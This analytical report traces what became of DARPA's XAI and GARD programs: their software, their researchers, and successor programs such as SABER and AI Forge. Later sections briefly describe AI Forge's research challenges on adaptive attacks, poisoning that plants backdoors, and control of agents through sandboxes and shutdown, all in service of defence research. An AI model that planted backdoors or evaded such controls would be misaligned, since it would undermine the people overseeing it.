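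The intended users are testers without AI expertise, whom the CDAO aimed to help reach "an ~80-90% solution", according to its February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*. A tester at an Air Force base is unlikely to have time to learn Armory's containers and configuration files just to check one model. DARPA had expected its tools to need adapting. Matt Turek said in March 2024 that the CDAO could customize GARD's tools for military use, DefenseScoop reported.

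In 2023, while GARD was still running, Two Six Technologies made a direct copy of Armory for JATIC and started to rebuild it. The company kept the copy on a closed server at first because the CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source code. Two Six's *Armory open-source strategy*, a document for JATIC's leaders, proposed publishing the new version as the next release of Armory. JATIC would then take its copy from the public one, so that everyone had the same code, but its internal notes would stay private.

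The result was armory-library, a set of parts that users can build into their own programs. The old Armory was a complete test system run from the command line. An example from Two Six Technologies tests a classifier that recognizes 101 kinds of food, using the same step-by-step attack as adversarial training. Two Six's *Armory-library* acknowledges both DARPA's contract for the old Armory and a JATIC contract issued through the Army.

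The JATIC agreements with Two Six and Kitware have nearly identical numbers, with 2035 and 2032 as their respective last four digits. The same contracting office probably issued them together in fiscal 2023, so the CDAO picked up a tool from each DARPA program at about the same time. The CDAO began sponsoring the GARD tool before DARPA's sponsorship ended, so the same engineers could continue working on it.

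Models from different makers take in images and return answers in different formats, so combining the tools required a common way of connecting them. JATIC defined standard forms for classifiers, detectors, datasets and image alterations. Once a developer has written one adapter for a tool, the tool can work with any model that follows the standard.

Kitware put its adapters in a separate package. The release notes for the package's first version, *v0.2.0*, list adapters for JATIC's classifiers and detectors and an example that tests whether xaitk-saliency works with Armory. That example is the most direct link between XAI and GARD in software. A tester could use Armory to measure how much an attack reduces a detector's accuracy, then use a saliency map to see whether the detector was responding to the attacker's patch instead of a truck beside it.

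The example shows that the two tools can run together, but it doesn't show whether testers routinely combine them or learn anything useful from doing so. Kitware called the package "a placeholder for future functionality" at that stage. The company was also exploring a similar combination with its Natural Robustness Toolkit, which tests how well models perform under ordinary problems such as blur. That toolkit came from work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so JATIC was also collecting tools from outside DARPA.

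### The CDAO's condition in 2026

JATIC depends on funding from the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense when it took over the tools. The office now reports to the department's chief technology officer, and some analysts warned that the move could sideline its work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told the outlet that the opposite had happened and that his office could now concentrate on delivering AI. As a senior official there, he would be unlikely to say in public that it had lost influence.

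The same chief technology officer also oversees DARPA. This could make future handovers easier, since one official can now tell both the agency that develops a tool and the office that receives it to cooperate. That official must also divide attention between research and testing.

The office's priorities may matter more to JATIC than the organization chart. In May, Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee about the AI Acceleration Strategy that the department had released in January. He said the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to extend it to more than three million users. His testimony is consistent with two outcomes for testing. Faster adoption could increase demand for it, because every new system needs checking, or could make managers want to shorten it because it delays deployment.

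The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* still listed JATIC as a testing resource in July 2026. Keeping a web listing costs almost nothing, so this is weak evidence of a healthy budget. Kitware announced a one-year, $2.2 million Phase II award to continue its two toolkits. The announcement is undated, but the award followed a fiscal 2023 agreement, so the funded year may well be over. In July 2026, Kitware still offered both toolkits in *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, where it credited both DARPA and the CDAO with funding its testing tools.

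The tools could also lose relevance while someone still maintains them. Xaitk-saliency mostly explains image models, but the CDAO's account of its recent history includes GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service. A heat map over a photo will be little help to someone checking a chatbot's summary of an intelligence report. Kitware is developing a separate toolkit for generative AI. However, drones and satellites still depend on image models, which GARD's patches were meant to fool.

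### Which tools were still maintained

The two tables below cover the software. The first shows who paid for each tool.

| Tool and maker | During the program | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| xaitk-saliency (Kitware) | DARPA, Air Force | CDAO |
| Armory (Two Six) | DARPA | Replaced by armory-library |
| armory-library (Two Six) | DARPA, JATIC | JATIC |
| ART (IBM) | IBM, DARPA | IBM |
| MART (Intel) | DARPA | No active maintenance |

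The second table gives the latest signs of activity. The xaitk-saliency figures come from DepScope's *xaitk-saliency* and a later DepScope reading, and the armory-library figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*.

| Tool | Last release | Last code change | Use | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xaitk-saliency | 0.14.2, by February 2026 | – | 377 downloads a week | February and May 2026 |
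| Armory | 0.19.2, November 2023 | January 2024 | 227 downloads a month, 183 stars | August 2025 |
| armory-library | 24.6.1, June 2024 | July 2025 | 61 downloads a month, 18 stars | July and August 2025 |
| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | About December 2025 | 6,028 stars | March and June 2026 |
| MART | 0.2.1 or later | Archived July 2026 (unofficial mirror) | 21 stars | July 2026 or later |

Automated ratings of these projects are less useful than the dates. DepScope scored xaitk-saliency 59 out of 100 in February 2026 and rated it safe to use. By May, the advice had changed to "use with caution" even though the score had risen to 62.

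Armory-library is the hardest case to classify because it was still maintained for its sponsor, but much less so for the public. Two Six had promised JATIC's other contractors a release every quarter, and it published twelve versions in the first eleven months. It then released nothing for at least fourteen months. Three people made 73 code changes in the year to July 2025, but an outsider who installed the package that summer would have received code more than a year old, without any of those changes.

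The old Armory had almost four times as many downloads as its replacement. The change of name is probably one reason, since the old installation command still works and anyone who follows a tutorial from 2022 will get the 2023 version. Automated programs that copy or test software also inflate download counts. People inside the Pentagon may get armory-library from JATIC's own server, and those downloads would not be included in the public figures.

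Each maintained tool had an organization that wanted it for its own work and paid people to maintain it. IBM had made ART part of its research on trustworthy AI, and JATIC needed tools for military testers. Intel's researchers used MART in their GARD work, but the company made no commitment to the code after that. As far as anyone can tell from these records, quality does not explain why some tools were maintained and others were not. Licensing does not explain it either, since DARPA chose to publish all of the code openly, which allowed others to continue the work.

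Armory-library had only 18 stars and was about as obscure as MART, but it had three active developers because the CDAO wanted it. Popularity does offer some protection. Thousands of people have noticed ART, and some might take it over if IBM lost interest. Two Six allows only its own staff to approve changes to armory-library, and Ecosyste.ms found no other public code repository that depended on it. If JATIC stopped paying, someone outside the company would have to copy the code and start a new project to continue it.

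Timing helped too. Two Six began adapting Armory for JATIC at least a year before GARD's funding ended, while its original developers were still there to explain it. XAI ended before the CDAO existed, and Kitware needed an interim sponsor. Five tools are too few to separate the effect of timing from that of having a committed user, especially since JATIC provided both for Armory. ART had a committed owner from the beginning and didn't need a handover.

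## Where the researchers and program managers went

Two Six's engineers could keep working on Armory because the CDAO paid them to. Most XAI and GARD researchers had no software that another office wanted to adopt, so what they had learned would outlast the programs only if they, their colleagues or their students kept using it.

### How to trace a research team

The names of XAI researchers are easy to find because Gunning's November 2017 update lists the *principal investigators* of all twelve teams, along with many of their colleagues. A principal investigator leads a funded project and answers to the sponsor for its work.

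The list of known GARD participants is incomplete. In April 2020, the technology news site Protocol reported that DARPA had selected 17 organizations, and it named seven of them. Slashdot's *DARPA is Pouring Millions Into a New AI Defense Program* reproduces the passage. DARPA credits five organizations with the program's shared tools, including IBM, which is also among Protocol's seven. The University of Maryland announced its own award. That makes 12 known organizations, so at least five of the 17 are missing.

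Biographies and later papers show what people did next, and acknowledgment lines show who paid. Some of these lines are clear. *Boosted CVaR Classification*, for example, names GARD and gives the agreement number, HR00112020006. In that number, HR0011 stands for DARPA's contracting office, 20 for fiscal 2020, and 2 for a cooperative agreement, while 0006 is a serial number.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) acknowledges DARPA support under HR00112020003, three places earlier in the series, and cites research on poisoning attacks. GARD is a reasonable guess, but DARPA uses the same series for many programs, so the number alone can't confirm it. Aleksander Mądry's DARPA contract, listed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is uncertain for the same reason. That contract also dates from fiscal 2020, and Protocol listed his university, MIT, among GARD's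 performers.

Even when researchers' later work clearly continues what a program funded, it rarely shows how much the program mattered, because most performers held several grants at once. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Tom Goldstein and Yogesh Balaji acknowledge support from GARD, three other DARPA programs, an Air Force program and the National Science Foundation. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) lists GARD and five other grants. If either group kept working on robustness after GARD ended, any of its other sponsors might deserve the credit.

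One paper published after a program ends doesn't show that the team stayed together, because researchers often publish months after they finish an experiment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, for example, acknowledged GARD but appeared in November 2024, after the program's last budget year.

### The twelve XAI teams

Many of these teams had formed to meet Gunning's call for mixed expertise, and some were spread across distant cities. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, had partners in Toronto, Guelph and San Diego. Eric Ragan of Texas A&M belonged to two teams at once. When the funding ended, most of these people already had separate employers and projects to go back to.

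| Team | Leader in 2017 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) | Robert Hoffman | His group published a revised satisfaction scale in 2023 |
| Oregon State | Alan Fern | Members kept running user studies together |
| Rutgers | Patrick Shafto | Became a DARPA program manager in 2023 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Geoff Gordon | Teammate Zico Kolter worked on robustness |
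| Raytheon BBN | William Ferguson | A member of the MIT group took its methods to language models |
| UC Berkeley | Trevor Darrell | Partner Kitware maintained xaitk-saliency |
| Charles River Analytics | Brian Ruttenberg | Published results in 2021; not traced later |
| UCLA | Song-Chun Zhu | Not traced |
| PARC | Mark Stefik | Not traced |
| SRI International | Giedrius Burachas, Mohamed Amer | Not traced |
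| UT Dallas | Vibhav Gogate | Not traced |
| Texas A&M | Xia Hu | Not traced |

A team listed as "not traced" may still be together and working on the same subject. Several of these leaders are professors with long publication records, and determining whether they continued their XAI work, and with whom, would require a close reading of their papers since 2021.

Hoffman's group most clearly lasted, since it was still revising its 2018 measures five years later. At Oregon State, three people from the project later ran the 69-person experiment on prediction measures. This is good evidence that a few members kept working together, but not that the whole team did.

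### GARD's known performers

GARD's teams are harder to follow because fewer of their leaders have been publicly named. The University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award* names a team of six professors. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, gives a slightly lower figure and says that part of the project would build on earlier joint research by Goldstein and his colleague John Dickerson.

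By 2023, Goldstein's group had turned to watermarks and jailbreaks, partly with GARD funding. Soheil Feizi's group at Maryland had also received money from the program, although the announcement did not list him among the team's six professors.

Intel was prime contractor for a team with Georgia Tech and named Jason Martin as its principal investigator. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) came from speech researchers who had a GARD award and all worked at the same Johns Hopkins center. Neither group's later work is confirmed. Intel stopped maintaining its MART software, but its researchers may have continued to study attacks.

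| GARD organization | Later record |
|---|---|
| IBM | Still led development of ART in 2025 |
| Two Six Technologies | Still developing armory-library in 2025 |
| Maryland | Working on language models by 2023; not traced later |
| Carnegie Mellon | Working on language models by 2023; not traced later |
| Intel, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins, MIT, SRI, MITRE, University of Chicago, Google Research | Not traced after the program |

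The counts for both programs are:

| Outcome | XAI teams | GARD organizations |
|---|---|---|
| A group continued together after the program | 2 | 2 |
| A leader, member or partner continued; the rest not traced | 4 | 0 |
| Active near the program's end; not traced later | 1 | 2 |
| Not traced after the program | 5 | 8 |
| Confirmed to have left the subject | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The zeros in the "left the subject" row reflect a weakness of the method. Researchers who stay in a field keep publishing papers that mention it, but those who leave seldom announce it. XAI also looks better than GARD partly because it ended three years earlier, which gave its researchers more time to leave a record. Neither column shows whether most teams survived or dispersed.

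### The program managers

David Gunning came to DARPA in December 2015 on loan from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, according to an archived DARPA staff page. This was his third period as a program manager there. One of his earlier programs produced technology behind Apple's Siri. Between periods at DARPA, he held senior jobs at companies including PARC, which later led an XAI team. He had retired by 2021. He helped write the XAI program's retrospective but was no longer at DARPA to argue for a successor.

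Matt Turek stayed much longer. He led a computer vision team at Kitware before joining DARPA, according to the agency's page on him. Kitware was already a partner on Berkeley's XAI team when he moved, so his move can't explain how the company entered the program. He later took over XAI, became deputy director of the Information Innovation Office in May 2022, and was its acting director from September 2025.

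Turek was deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD when the CDAO began taking over GARD's tools. He had already seen XAI end without an organization to take over its software for the long term. He may have applied that experience to GARD, but the CDAO's arrival is a simpler explanation for the better handover.

DARPA's *Patrick Lincoln* records that Lincoln became the office's director in October 2025. DARPA renamed it the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) identifies J.F. Mergen as its deputy director. Turek had probably left the deputy director job by then, and his next post is unconfirmed. The later jobs of Hava Siegelmann and Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, are also unconfirmed.

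Support staff can also carry knowledge between programs. Jennifer Yunyan Wang, a neuroscientist working as a DARPA contractor, gave technical support to both XAI and GARD and co-wrote XAI's retrospective. She is not on either program's list of performers.

### From performer to program manager

Patrick Shafto's XAI team was the smallest on Gunning's slides, with two named researchers, both at Rutgers. They worked on *Bayesian teaching*, which explains a model's decision by choosing the training examples that best convey it. If a model labels a face "angry", the user sees similar faces from the training data and some dissimilar ones for contrast.

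Patrick Shafto joined DARPA in September 2023 to develop programs in AI, mathematics and what the agency calls human-machine symbiosis, according to DARPA's page on him. He remains a professor at Rutgers. In 2019, while XAI was still running, he co-founded Redpoll, a startup focused on human-centered AI.

Shafto remained interested in problems close to Bayesian teaching, where a user has to draw the right conclusion from the examples the system picks. In the Future of Life Institute profile *Patrick Shafto*, he describes mathematical work on communication between people and AI, including proofs that it can still work when the two sides do not share all the same assumptions.

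His move gave an XAI researcher influence over what DARPA funds, which can help a field more than another grant. But DARPA hired him for mathematics as well as AI, and his programs don't simply continue his XAI work.

Other officials came from organizations that had worked on XAI. Lincoln led SRI's computing division before he became office director. DARPA's *Susmit Jha* says Jha led research on "trustworthy, robust, and interpretable AI" at SRI and became a program manager in August 2025. Mergen was chief scientist at Raytheon BBN until he joined the agency in January 2020, according to DARPA's *John-Francis Mergen*. None of the three appears among the XAI researchers on Gunning's slides, and Mergen's field was cybersecurity. DARPA regularly recruits from organizations it has funded, so these moves are weak evidence of XAI's influence.

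### Colleagues and students

Zico Kolter and Pradeep Ravikumar were both on Carnegie Mellon's XAI team, which tried to explain agents that learn by trial and error. They later co-wrote *Boosted CVaR Classification* with GARD funding, the only confirmed case of named XAI researchers working together again under GARD. MIT, Georgia Tech and SRI also took part in both programs, but possibly with different people.

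Kolter changed subjects before XAI ended, publishing his paper on randomized smoothing halfway through the program. He later served on the committee for the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The thesis cites the Maryland group's tests of jailbreak defenses, so a student outside that team was already building on its work.

Students may have done more than their professors to keep XAI's ideas in use. Gunning's slides list only Antonio Torralba for MIT's part of the Raytheon team and omit David Bau, then a doctoral student in Torralba's group. After XAI ended, Bau adapted the method for rewriting image generators for use on language models. The slides also omit Jonathan Dodge and Jeff Druce, first authors on the Oregon State and Charles River papers about user studies.

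An official list of investigators therefore omits some of the people most likely to spread a program's methods. It also favors well-known researchers such as Kolter and Bau, who are easy to follow because they publish often and others discuss their work. A doctoral student who learned to run user studies while working on XAI and now tests medical software at a hospital might use the program's lessons every week and never appear in a search.

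### Universities, contractors and company laboratories

For ten of the 24 entries in the counts, some work is confirmed to have continued beyond the program or, for Maryland's and Carnegie Mellon's GARD work, into its last years. Charles River is not among the ten because its 2021 paper reports the XAI work itself. Six of the ten are university entries: Oregon State, Rutgers, MIT, Maryland, and Carnegie Mellon, which counts twice because it took part in both programs. The other four are two contractors (Two Six and Kitware), a company laboratory (IBM), and a nonprofit institute (Hoffman's IHMC).

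More universities than any other type of organization continued this research, but universities also led seven of the twelve XAI teams and make up half of the known GARD organizations. Their share of the continuations is about proportional to their share of the participants. Academics are also easier to trace because they publish and usually name their funders, while a contractor may continue the same work for a customer who wants it kept private.

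University researchers mostly applied a question or method they already had to new systems, as the Maryland and MIT groups did when language models became important. Grants from several sponsors could support this work. The companies kept software, either for the CDAO or for their own research, so their continued work depended more on one organization's plans.

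## The DARPA programs that came next

DARPA did not renew either XAI or GARD. Between 2022 and 2026, it started at least five other programs that studied some of the same questions.

| Program | Began | Aim | Link to XAI or GARD | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the Moment | 2022 | Learn when people will trust an algorithm with a hard decision | First run by Matt Turek, XAI's last manager | Not traced |
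| AI Quantified (AIQ) | 2024 | Guarantee mathematically what an AI system can do | Run by Patrick Shafto, who led an XAI team | Not traced |
| SABER | 2025 | Attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses | Attacks of the kinds GARD studied | Not traced |
| CLARA | February 2026 | Combine machine learning with automated reasoning | Revives one of XAI's approaches | Not traced |
| AI Forge | June 2026 | Advance interpretability, control and robustness | Covers both programs' subjects | $40 million (reported) |

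### Trust, guarantees and attacks

The In the Moment program deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which patient to treat first after a bombing. Experienced medics may disagree, so researchers can't grade an algorithm against a correct answer. Instead, they study how trusted people make such decisions, build algorithms that decide in similar ways, and test whether people are willing to delegate to those algorithms.

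This continues XAI's work on trust without relying on explanations. Willingness to delegate is closer to a commander's real choice than a score on a trust questionnaire. Charles River's StarCraft players made a small version of that choice when deciding whether to hand a squad to the agent. But a medic may trust an algorithm because it makes the same mistakes she does, so willingness to delegate doesn't show that the algorithm decides well.

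With AIQ, Shafto returned to AI assurance but not to explanation, since the program concerns what a system can do. A randomized smoothing certificate covers one image and changes to it up to a stated size, but a guarantee of capability would have to cover tasks that nobody has tested. If a model reads 950 of 1,000 test maps correctly, an engineer can estimate how well it will read similar maps, but she can't assume the same accuracy on maps of another country with different symbols. For that, she would need a theory of which differences between maps affect the model's accuracy. Even if AIQ produces such a theory, a guarantee would not tell a user why the model misread a particular map.

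SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) funds a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, to test military systems that use AI, such as autonomous vehicles. The team can combine adversarial inputs with hacking and electronic warfare, so it can find problems that would not show up in GARD's photos and simulations. For example, a vehicle might still work when there is a patch on a sign but fail when someone also jams its navigation. Finding a weakness does not repair it, so SABER continues GARD's testing more than its search for defenses.

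### Learning combined with logic

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) returns to an approach Gunning invited in 2016, building models that people can read from the outset. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reported DARPA's complaint that developers usually attach reasoning software to a language model or similar system as an extra, and that the results typically have weak assurance and lack real safeguards. DARPA wants the two parts tightly integrated.

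*Automated reasoning* is software that derives conclusions from facts and rules and can show every step. Suppose a neural network identifies a vehicle in a drone photo as an ambulance, and a rule forbids attacks on ambulances. The reasoning software concludes that the drone must not attack, and an officer can check the steps. But if the network mistakes the ambulance for a truck, the conclusion can be wrong even if every later step is valid. The proof doesn't make the network's identification any more certain. DARPA plans to include Bayesian models, which work with probabilities and might help make the conclusion reflect the network's uncertainty.

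### Where AI Forge came from

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. People outside government were asking for similar research. A month earlier, Kraprayoon (2025) had argued in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that wider use of AI required urgent work on understanding and evaluating unexpected behavior, securing hardware, and preparing for large numbers of AI agents.

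In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight companies that develop the most capable AI models and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a set of research challenges. On June 1, DARPA published 15 of them in a roadmap, *AI Forge*, which it promised to update every six months.

In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge said that companies have huge models and the computers to run them, while universities do deep research and train future researchers. He said some research needs both, so AI Forge would bring companies and universities together in a forum with government agencies.

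DARPA also argued that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, since Anthropic and other companies already fund interpretability research, and any company that sells a chatbot has a reason to prevent jailbreaks. The argument is stronger for needs specific to the military, such as stopping an agent that handles files at several classification levels from leaking information between levels.

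### How a university wins a Project Venture

AI Forge pays for research through *Project Ventures*, university-led projects that last up to a year. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected each project to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and planned several awards a year. By August, the forum had a lower limit for its first round, $1.5 million per project.

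Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. The forum's website, run by the company GovSignals, describes the process in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Suppose a professor wants to study why AI agents fail during long tasks:

1. Her university joins the forum, and Riverside sends its members a call for proposals.
2. She writes a five-page abstract on one of the challenges and gets a signed endorsement from her university.
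3. Riverside sends the abstract to the program's Governing Council, which decides who will be invited to Pitch Day.
4. She or a co-leader presents the project, in person or online.
5. If the council selects it, Riverside negotiates a subcontract with her university.
6. She has 12 months to do the research, and her team then demonstrates the results to the council.

She must spend at least a fifth of her time on the project. The $1.5 million limit covers salaries, students, travel and overhead. Cloud computing doesn't count toward it, which matters because a university may not be able to afford experiments on the largest models.

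Each university may submit only one abstract per round. A university with both an interpretability group and a robustness group, as Carnegie Mellon had during XAI and GARD, would have to choose between them before DARPA saw either proposal. The rule keeps the number of abstracts manageable, but it also means that what DARPA can fund depends partly on universities' internal politics.

The funding is similar to the $800,000 to $2 million a year that Gunning planned for each XAI team, but XAI ran for four years. Oregon State's team needed a series of studies to get from 4-Towers to its review procedure. A team funded for one year could run one such study but would struggle to build on it without another award.

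Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. The five companies and nonprofit institutes that led XAI teams could not lead one, nor could IBM and Two Six Technologies, which maintained GARD's best-known software. Companies can join as partners if Riverside approves. The forum encourages teams to release their work under Apache 2.0, a license that lets others reuse and change the code but, as with Intel's toolkit, does not guarantee that anyone will maintain it.

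AI Forge has possible users involved from the start. The CDAO, which took over tools from XAI and GARD through JATIC, is one of its government sponsors, and DARPA hopes that frontier companies will invest in promising ideas. AI Forge is starting from a better position than XAI did, but none of these organizations has publicly promised to maintain any particular project's results.

### Members and awards

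DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and the forum listed 129 member institutions in August. These members included all seven universities that had led XAI teams and all six known to have worked on GARD, as well as Northeastern, where David Bau now works. Their membership is weak evidence that the old teams were coming back, because so many universities joined and an institution can join without any researchers who worked on either program.

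By late August, the first round had closed and the forum had no active Project Ventures, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. DARPA's program page listed no winners in late October, and neither did the forum's home page on November 25. Some universities may have won awards or started negotiations without an announcement. Even if none had, the pace would not be unusually slow, because XAI's teams began work nine months after DARPA called for proposals.

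The reported $40 million comes from a Pentagon press release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release lists AI Forge among joint interests with NSF but doesn't give the period covered or each agency's share. If all the money went to projects funded at the first round's limit, it would pay for 26, with nothing left for computing or administration. The total is less than XAI's estimated $73 million, though the two figures may cover different lengths of time.

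### What DARPA asks about interpretability now

In the AI Forge roadmap, interpretability means making an AI system's behavior, decisions and effects understandable to people. DARPA uses the word as broadly as it used "explainable" in XAI.

Gunning had wanted a drone operator to be able to ask "why did you do that?" DARPA now wants to know why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions. These agents set goals, make plans, use software tools and update a memory as they work. For example, an agent ordering spare parts might buy the wrong engine at step 40 because it misread a stock list at step 3. A saliency map for step 40 might highlight the part number on the order form, but it would not show that the error began with the stock list.

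In one challenge, researchers must find the cause of such a failure without access to the model's internals. XAI's "model induction" teams also treated models as black boxes, but they mostly explained single decisions. AI Forge calls for tools that reliably record everything an agent does, so that investigators can trace a failure back through many steps and decide who was responsible.

Another challenge is to identify causes inside the model. DARPA says that many methods show only that a feature mattered, but that academic research has begun to do better. The MIT group had done some of this work with XAI money when it switched units on and off and measured the effects. AI Forge's teams would have to make such methods work on much larger models and use them to predict how a model will behave under stress, not just to explain what it has already done.

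DARPA also wants software that automatically produces explanations for people in different jobs. This fits the XAI leaders' conclusion that no single explanation suits everyone. The roadmap includes a warning that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. Chatbots have made this a bigger risk than it was in 2017.

DARPA calls for "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" but does not ask for user studies, XAI's main way of checking explanations, in any of the five interpretability challenges. Researchers could build a benchmark by planting a fault in an agent and checking whether the explanation identifies it. They would still need to test people to learn whether a tired operator could find the fault in time, since Khanna and colleagues' participants had missed most errors. A university can still propose a user study.

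### What DARPA asks about robustness now

GARD's call focused on classifiers and detectors that received doctored images, sound or video. In one of AI Forge's challenges, the attacker can interact with a system many times and learn from its responses. The attacker may be another AI system that makes thousands of attempts a second. DARPA wants defenses that detect this probing and change their response during the attack.

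The goal is to make attacks take more time and computing power while keeping the system usable. A spy who needs a month and a large computing budget to fool a system is less dangerous than one who needs an afternoon. This goal is more modest than GARD's original aim and close to Jain and colleagues' case for imperfect defenses.

DARPA also returns to poisoning, which is now harder to defend against. Nobody can check all the data in a training set gathered from the internet, and DARPA notes that a small, fixed number of corrupted files can be enough to plant a backdoor. It therefore asks for models that limit the influence of suspect data, and for tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the files that caused it.

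DARPA also wants to secure systems that keep learning while in use. Using such systems is debatable, because an enemy who can control what they see can influence what they learn. Retraining a model at intervals instead would let engineers inspect the new data first. DARPA argues that this is often too slow for a battlefield and that the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks.

Some of its other aims are as ambitious as GARD's. DARPA wants designs for groups of cooperating agents that make it impossible for an attacker to manipulate the group into a catastrophic failure, even after taking over some members. The history of image defenses is a reason to be skeptical. Researchers would first have to define every manipulation that counts, and an attacker would then look for one they left out.

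The final robustness challenge repeats much of GARD's work on testing. DARPA wants realistic threat models, repeatable evaluations and common measures of performance under adaptive attack. GARD had already produced Armory for shared tests and two formulas for scoring defenses, but the roadmap mentions none of these. It also lacks numerical targets like GARD's, so a team that finishes its year will have no published pass mark. DARPA's emphasis has moved from comparing researchers' defenses to producing evidence that an official could use to approve or reject a system.

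AI control, the third subject, had no direct counterpart in XAI or GARD. DARPA uses the term for techniques that make an AI system reliably do what people intend. They include *sandboxes*, which restrict the actions and data available to an agent, and ways to correct or stop an agent while it is running. An agent with access to a supply system or a weapon might act on its mistakes, whereas a classifier that labels an ambulance as a truck has no tools to do so.

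### The second agenda

By late November 2026, the forum had replaced the fifteen challenges with nine. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists them under four subjects, the newest being AI assurance. The site also uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name fits a September 29 executive order. NSF's *Super Intelligence* notes that the order led NSF to adopt the term "super intelligence".

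| Subject | Challenges in June | Challenges in November |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2 |

The two remaining interpretability challenges are predicting a failure as it develops and identifying its cause. Explanations for people in different jobs, the part of the June list closest to XAI, no longer have their own challenge, and neither do robustness benchmarks. The headings alone don't show whether DARPA dropped these topics or folded them into broader challenges.

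The forum's assurance topics include how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, which was an interpretability challenge in June. Another is how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. This question would have been useful for GARD, because a defense that passed its tests one year could fail against an attack published the next.

Frequent revisions help DARPA keep up with the technology, but DARPA could revise its challenges twice before a 12-month project finishes. A team that needs a second award to complete its work may have to reframe that work to fit a different challenge.

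### Did DARPA lose the thread?

One reading of this history is that DARPA forgot what it had learned. AI Forge launched five years after XAI ended, and the request to return to interpretability came from the White House. By then, Gunning had retired and Turek had probably moved on. The roadmap does not mention XAI or GARD, and its authors call for explanations but not for tests of them on users.

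The roadmap doesn't mention XAI or GARD, but it doesn't discuss any other earlier DARPA program either, and its only footnote is to the AI Action Plan. The two programs may be missing because the roadmap didn't need a history, not because they were unfamiliar. The absence of user studies is stronger evidence, because it affects what researchers will do.

The other reading is that DARPA returned when the technology had changed enough to raise new questions. This explains most of the June list. XAI's teams could not have studied how a language-model agent uses tools, and when GARD began in 2019, few people worried about one AI system attacking another at high speed. DARPA also kept working on related problems in the meantime. Turek moved from explanation to delegated decisions, Shafto from explaining models to measuring their capabilities, and SABER took attacks from the laboratory to military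 equipment.

The second reading is more convincing for robustness. SABER began within about a year of GARD's last budget year, and AI Forge's modest goal of making attacks take more resources fits what researchers had learned about the limits of defenses. The gap in defense research was also short, since AI Forge launched less than two years after GARD's funding ended.

The charge that DARPA failed to follow through on its earlier work has more merit for explainability than for robustness. People and ideas from XAI carried over into In the Moment and AIQ, but neither program was mainly about giving users reasons for a system's outputs. When DARPA returned to that problem in 2026, it asked researchers to explain much more complicated systems but made it optional to test whether anyone could use the explanations.

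## What the record shows about fixed-term funding

DARPA returned to explainability in 2026, five years after XAI ended, which raises the question of whether it should have kept the program going. The histories of XAI and GARD can't answer this on their own, because DARPA renewed neither program and nobody knows what a longer one would have achieved. It is also unknown how research on explainability or robustness would have developed without DARPA's funding.

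Judging whether XAI was worth its cost is a separate problem from judging its fixed term. The first requires a comparison with a world in which DARPA spent nothing on explanation, and the second with a world in which DARPA extended the program.

### What a fair comparison would need

An economist who wanted to measure GARD's effect could compare teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly lost. Both groups wanted to do the work, and reviewers rated them almost equally. She would then subtract the losers' change in output from the winners' change:

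Effect = (W₂ − W₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

W₁ and W₂ are the winners' output before and after the award, and L₁ and L₂ are the losers'. Suppose the winners went from 10 papers a year on robustness to 16, and the losers went from 10 to 14. The winners gained six papers a year, but the losers' gain suggests that four of those would have come anyway because the whole field was growing. The award's effect is therefore two papers a year. Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It works only if the two groups would have grown equally without the award.

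The public record doesn't allow this calculation for GARD. At least five of its 17 winners are still unidentified, and a list of losers would be even harder to assemble. Even with complete lists, comparing the two groups would understate GARD's effect if the program helped everyone in the field, since the losers could read the winners' papers and download their tools.

Measuring the effect of the fixed term would require comparing teams whose program ended with similar teams whose program continued, but XAI and GARD provide only the first group.

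### Tools that began outside the programs

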